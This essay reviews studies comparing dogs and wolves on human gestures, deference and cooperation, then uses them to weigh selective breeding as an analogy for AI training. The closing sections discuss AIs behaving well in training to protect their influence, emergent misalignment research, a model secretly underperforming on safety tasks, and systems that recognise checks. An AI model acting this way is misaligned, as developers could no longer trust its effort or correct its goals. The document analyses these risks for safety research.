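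Salomons and colleagues also compared the 13 young dogs with 13 wolves aged 12 weeks, since only five wolves were as young as the dogs. The young dogs got 70.5% right on pointing and the wolves 57.7%. They report this difference as significant (p = 0.048), but they used a one-tailed test, and an ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.096. The difference was much larger for the marker, at 85.9% against 56.4%, and would be significant on any reasonable test. Age could still matter, because a 12-week-old wolf may be warier of strangers than a younger one, but within this sample the wolves' scores hardly changed with age.

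Overall, the young dogs probably had an advantage with human signals, especially the marker, despite less contact with people. Moving into a home doesn't explain the advantage.

### Skill with gestures or ease with strangers?

Hansen Wheat and colleagues have a better argument about approaching strangers. They compared models of success on the pointing test using AIC, a measure of how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. The model based on willingness to approach a stranger scored 404.25, the one based on species scored 404.75, and the one based on both scored 405.55, so the three were effectively tied.

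They infer that willingness to approach is enough to explain the dogs' advantage. But the scores show only that it predicts success about as well as species does, as we would expect when nearly all the bold animals are dogs and nearly all the wary ones are wolves. Salomons and colleagues agree that their data can't separate the effects of willingness to approach and species. For the same reason, they can't claim to have shown that dogs have a special skill with gestures either.

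Salomons and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of the fear explanation. Animals had to approach a bowl whether they chose correctly or not, and the two bowls were equally far from the experimenter. Every animal had also passed a memory test that required the same approach. Twelve other wolves were too nervous around strangers to provide any data, so the analysis included only the bolder wolves, which probably narrowed the gap between dogs and wolves.

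But a wolf calm enough to walk up to a bowl could pay less attention to the person behind it than a dog would. It had to watch the person in the pointing test but only the food in the memory test. Greater interest in people could therefore help dogs on the pointing test but not the memory test, even without any special understanding of gestures. Salomons and colleagues also found that the young dogs touched the hand or the marker before a correct choice in under 5% of trials. That makes it less likely that they were simply going to the hand, but a hand can draw an animal to one side without being touched.

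It would help to test wolves with someone they know well. The experimenters in the 2021 study were all strangers to the animals, and Hansen Wheat and colleagues note that even extensively socialised wolves stay wary of unfamiliar people.

### What can heritability show?

In the same year, Emily Bray and colleagues tried to measure the role of genes directly. They tested 375 eight-week-old puppies from a service-dog organisation, which Smithsonian Magazine identifies as Labrador and golden retrievers. About 70% followed a pointing gesture correctly on the first trial. The University of Arizona explains that the researchers knew each puppy's pedigree, so they could check whether closer relatives had more similar scores. The researchers estimated that genes accounted for more than 40% of the variation in following a pointing gesture and in looking at a person's face.

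This is much better evidence about differences among dogs than about the difference between dogs and wolves. Heritability describes variation within one population under its current living conditions. Height, for instance, can be highly heritable among well-fed people and among badly fed people, even if the gap between the two groups comes entirely from food. A trait can also be genetic even when its heritability is low. Dogs have four legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number among dogs is close to zero, since most three-legged dogs have had an accident or an operation.

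The estimate does show that breeders could change the trait by selecting for it. Nobody knows whether early dogs varied in the same way, or whether people chose them for the trait. A researcher quoted in Axios' *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021) took the study to suggest that people had selected for this ability, but heritability in modern retrievers can't show that they did.

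It's also unclear what the puppies inherited. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, point out that the finger stayed close to the cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed just by being drawn to that spot. The puppies also had daily contact with people, so they had chances to learn. The pointing test always came after a marker test, when some puppies may have been tired, so Cimarelli and Range suggest the inherited difference could be in how long a puppy can pay attention.

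The evidence from the other tasks is mixed. The tendency to approach the experimenter was less heritable than following a point, which is slight evidence that following a point isn't just friendliness. But using the marker was also less heritable, at under 20%, which is hard to explain if dogs use the same inherited understanding of human communication to follow both signals.

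## Did selection produce a cooperative disposition, and does the answer carry over to AI?

Dogs' success with people could come from four things: skill at reading signals, attraction to people, deference, or a cooperative disposition. Deference is a tendency to wait for a partner's lead and to yield in conflicts. A cooperative disposition is a lasting motive to work with a partner that holds across situations. There is fairly good evidence that dogs are more attracted to people than wolves are, and some evidence that they are more deferential, but little evidence that they have a stronger cooperative disposition.

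The pointing test can't separate these, because a skilled dog, a friendly dog and an obedient dog might all go to the right bowl. Other behaviour could:

| What selection may have changed | Behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|
| Skill at reading signals | The animal does better when a partner gives useful information, and has no advantage otherwise |
| Attraction to people | It seeks people out when there is no food and no task |
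| Deference | It waits and yields even when that costs it food |
| Cooperative disposition | It keeps a joint task going with different partners, even when it could get the food alone |

### A rope that takes two to pull

In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019) tested 15 wolves and 12 mixed-breed dogs at the Wolf Science Center in Austria. Keepers there raise both species by hand in the same way and then house them in packs. Food lay on a tray out of reach, with a rope running through the tray. If an animal and a person each pulled one end of the rope at the same time, the tray slid forward. If only one pulled, the rope came loose and the trial failed.

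Each animal's human partner was the trainer it had the best relationship with. The trainer could not talk to the animal, look at it or gesture, and pulled either in time with the animal or after three seconds regardless. Each animal had 36 trials. In half, it reached the tray about three seconds before the trainer, and in the other half the trainer got there first and chose an end of the rope.

Wolves succeeded in 61.5% of trials and dogs in 49%. There is no reason to expect an animal that doesn't understand the task to succeed half the time, so Range and colleagues' comparison of these scores with 50% means little. Comparing the species is more useful, and their model showed no clear difference (0.55 in log-odds, standard error 0.63). The 95% interval runs from wolves having about half the dogs' odds of success to having six times those odds. The study therefore gives no sign that dogs are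 better, though it doesn't show that the species are equally good.

The wolves and dogs differed much more in what they did when the trainer had taken the end of the rope they wanted. Fourteen of the 15 wolves stole the trainer's rope at least once, compared with two of the 12 dogs. If species made no difference, a split that lopsided toward the wolves would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The average wolf stole the rope in about seven of the 18 trials when it had the chance, and one stole it in all 18. Stealing did not benefit the wolves, because the trainer then stopped cooperating, and they did it less as the sessions went on.

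The dogs didn't take the rope from a person, but this restraint did not make them more successful. When the trainer arrived first, dogs got the food in 40% of trials and wolves in 50%, so the dogs were not simply better at switching to the free end.

Poor self-control does not seem to explain why the wolves stole the rope, although the Budapest group's proposal that domestication improved dogs' ability to hold back would predict that wolves have less of it. When wolves arrived first, they had to wait for the trainer before pulling, and an impulsive animal would have pulled the rope loose. The wolves succeeded in 88% of those trials, against 70% for dogs.

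Animals that did well enough went on to a second test, in which they had to solve two trays ten metres apart. Seven wolves and seven dogs took part. The trainer chose the first tray, then waited five seconds before walking to the second unless the animal went ahead. Wolves solved both trays in 76% of trials and dogs in 67%, again with no clear difference. But wolves took the lead to the second tray in 60% of trials and dogs in 35%. When the trainer led instead, dogs followed closely 70% of the time and wolves 42%, though that difference was barely significant (p = 0.046).

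"Wolves lead and dogs follow" therefore slightly oversimplifies the results. On the way to the first tray, dogs followed the trainer no more often than wolves did (60% against 62%). The sample was also small, with seven animals of each species, and unusually capable. The rope-stealing result is stronger evidence for deference. Animals also cooperated well when they led, failing to solve the second tray in only one of 120 trials, compared with 11 of the 78 in which they followed.

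### Two hypotheses about dogs

Range and Virányi (2015) proposed the canine cooperation hypothesis in *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*. Wolves hunt, defend territory and raise pups together, so they already pay close attention to their partners and tolerate them near food. On this view, dogs needed no extra selection for attentiveness or tolerance. They only had to lose their fear of people more easily, and could then treat humans the way wolves treat each other.

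In one experiment behind the hypothesis, a familiar person either hid a dead chick in one of three places or only pretended to. Both wolves and dogs distinguished real hiding from pretending. Wolves also followed a human's gaze as readily as another canine's. But Range and Virányi admit that domestication might still have changed these skills in dogs, and that wolves might have reached the same level through intensive contact with people. Equal scores in adults can't rule that out.

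The canine cooperation hypothesis explains why wolves succeed with the rope but not why they steal it. Range and colleagues therefore added the deferential behaviour hypothesis: after initial selection against fear, people favoured dogs that gave way to them, which reduced conflict over food and made dogs safer to live and work with. This goes further than the by-product hypothesis, which requires only selection against fear and aggression. The study shows that dogs and wolves with the same upbringing differ in deference, but it can't show that people selected for deference, which could have been a side effect of selection for low aggression.

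Dogs' behaviour with other dogs is the best evidence against a general cooperative disposition. The centre's dogs solved the rope task with a packmate in only 20% of trials, even after extensive training. Range and colleagues attribute this to how dogs handle conflict. Low-ranking dogs often won't approach food near a dominant dog, and dogs keep their distance after a fight, whereas wolves reconcile. The same dogs succeeded in 49% of trials with a human partner, perhaps because they expected no fight over the food.

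That comparison is confounded because the trainer was a far easier partner than any dog, always taking the free end and pulling within three seconds. Three wolves that had never seen the task succeeded with a human in 36%, 53% and 92% of trials, while four of five equally inexperienced pairs of wolves succeeded in 8% or less. The dogs had also practised with other dogs before they worked with people. Highly trained pet dogs from one household have cooperated with each other too, with their owner present. Still, wolves outperformed dogs when both worked with their own kind, which is hard to explain if domestication made dogs more cooperative in general.

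The rope task also doesn't show that either species wanted to cooperate. The food was out of reach without a partner, so even an animal that cared only about eating had good reason to work with one. A better test would add a second tray that the animal could open alone, or give food only to the partner.

### Genes for friendliness

Some of the evidence that selection changed dogs' attraction to people is genetic. *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome* (vonHoldt and colleagues, 2017) measured how much 18 dogs and 10 human-socialised wolves sought out people, and examined a stretch of DNA that matches one missing in people with Williams-Beuren syndrome, who tend to be strikingly friendly to strangers. Insertions and deletions in and around two genes there, *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*, were associated with greater sociability.

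This makes it plausible that a few genes have a large effect on friendliness, but 28 animals are very few for linking genes to behaviour. Dogs and wolves also differ in many other variants, so almost any variant common in dogs and rare in wolves will correlate with sociability across the two species. Testing whether the variants predict sociability among dogs alone would be more informative, but 18 dogs are too few to settle that. Even a firm link would concern attraction to people, which differs from a motive to work with people and is the rival explanation for dogs' success with gestures.

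### The breeding analogy for AI

People who train AI systems face a similar problem, because a system that behaves well in training may have any of several motives. Some writers on AI have looked to dogs for guidance. Developers train language models by gradient descent. They score a model's output, calculate how small changes to the numbers inside the model would affect the score, adjust the numbers to improve it, and repeat this many times.

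Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, has long compared training with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people don't care much about that for its own sake, and few are eager to donate to sperm or egg banks. By analogy, an AI that scores well in training may end up with goals other than the ones its training rewarded.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding is a closer analogy. If people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme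 carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond today's.

Christiano states this mostly without argument and calls the conclusion tentative. In the same post, he concedes two points to Yudkowsky that weaken the analogy. The first is that beyond some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training, because doing so protects their influence over the world. The second is that a system is more likely to learn an accurate picture of its surroundings than a general habit of being nice.

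Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the first of these points in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement, they illustrate why training may not determine what an AI pursues with the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any mix of these would get the barn painted. These motives would lead to different behaviour only in a new setting, or once the AI became much smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that a friendly chatbot is little evidence of what a superintelligent successor would pursue.

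*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an online reply to the book, presents dogs as a "somewhat reassuring" case. Breeders chose the settings in which dogs had to do well, as developers choose training data, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding because it adjusts the whole network directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up, and because a language model can represent a complicated idea such as human welfare, which a dog's genome can't.

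The point about precision seems right, but representing an idea is different from being motivated by it, as the essay itself says. The essay also describes superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners. This illustrates the barn problem well, because a dog that loves being looked after by people and a dog that cares about people would behave much the same until the first could get better care elsewhere.

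Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares answer the breeding argument by pointing out that selection controls only the traits that somebody checks. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they started from a familiar animal. Some critics respond that training favours simple solutions, so counting all the motives that could fit the data exaggerates the danger. That is a fair objection, but the simplest motive that fits the data may not be the one the developers intended.

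### How closely does training resemble breeding?

Breeders and developers both select mainly on behaviour. The Novosibirsk team chose foxes by how they reacted to a gloved hand, and developers choose models by what they write and do. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see a danger in this, since people will judge complex AI systems only by their outward traits. Boudry replies that dog breeders did the same for millennia without understanding genetics. This shows that breeding without understanding can produce good behaviour, but not that it produces the motive the breeders intended. Anyone who judged the Austrian wolves and dogs by success rates alone would have thought them alike and missed that only one species takes the rope.

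Whether the evidence from dogs applies to AI also depends on who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and decide what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Dogs are a guide only to breeder scenarios. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that current AI is domesticated in this sense, because companies decide which systems to build and release. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight and could design AI for war.

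The starting material is harder to compare. Dogs were selected from an animal that already cooperated with its own kind, and even control foxes could follow a pointing gesture. A language model also gives later training much to build on, because it has first learned to predict human writing. But that writing includes cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and training can bring out either.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. So the misaligned answers apparently came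 from the model learning something like the character of an assistant who would secretly supply flawed code, rather than from the flawed code itself.

A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), supports that reading. It linked the change to internal activity that also appears when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

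None of these experiments involved breeding, so any parallel with domestication is an inference. The spread of malice from a narrow set of examples does look like the correlated change breeders see when selection on one trait shifts another. That is mildly encouraging, because friendliness might spread the same way. But a few thousand examples could turn a helpful model malicious, and a few hundred could turn it back. We would not expect a lasting motive to change so easily, and nothing comparable seems to happen to tame foxes.

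The analogy is weakest when the system can work out what its selectors want. A fox kit does not know that its response to a glove will decide whether it breeds. But the Austrian wolves learned within six sessions to steal the rope less. Their behavior became more like that of dogs, most likely because they had learned what the trainer would tolerate, not because they had become deferential. An AI system that understands its own training could do the same on a much larger scale.

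Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish and aware system would try to undermine its own domestication, but they object that the argument may be circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection counts against the claim that selection will gradually make AI selfish. It doesn't answer the wider worry, because on Christiano's account a capable system with almost any aim would have a reason to behave well in training, and it could have acquired that aim by accident.

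In the later essay, Boudry makes the more radical objection that language models have no goals of their own, so what looks like deception is only an imitation of it. Even if he is right, developers still need to know when a model will stop doing what they asked.

To find out whether selection has produced a cooperative disposition, the people doing the selecting have to test behaviour outside the setting in which they selected it. Researchers did this by pairing dogs with other dogs, and found that the dogs' cooperation depended heavily on the partner. Developers could run a similar test on a language model by giving it equally hard coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. If the model did worse under one description, a lack of skill would be unlikely to explain the difference.

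Such a gap would mean that a model that seemed generally helpful could still withhold effort, without saying so, when the purpose of the work changed. This would not have to be selfish, since the model might object to the new purpose.

This hypothetical case also shows why it matters whether selection produces deference or a cooperative disposition. A purely deferential model would carry out even a bad request, whereas a cooperative one would say that it objected. Christiano's imagined breeders select for corrigibility and friendliness together, but dogs give us little reason to assume that this would also produce a motive to cooperate. Compared with wolves, the Austrian dogs yielded more to people but cooperated less with each other.

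The evidence from dogs has little bearing on the most ambitious part of Christiano's claim, that careful breeding would keep working far beyond human ability, because nobody has bred an animal that could outthink its breeders. The claim might be true if friendly and capable overseers keep checking as ability grows, but that depends on whether their checks can catch a system that can recognise when it is being checked.
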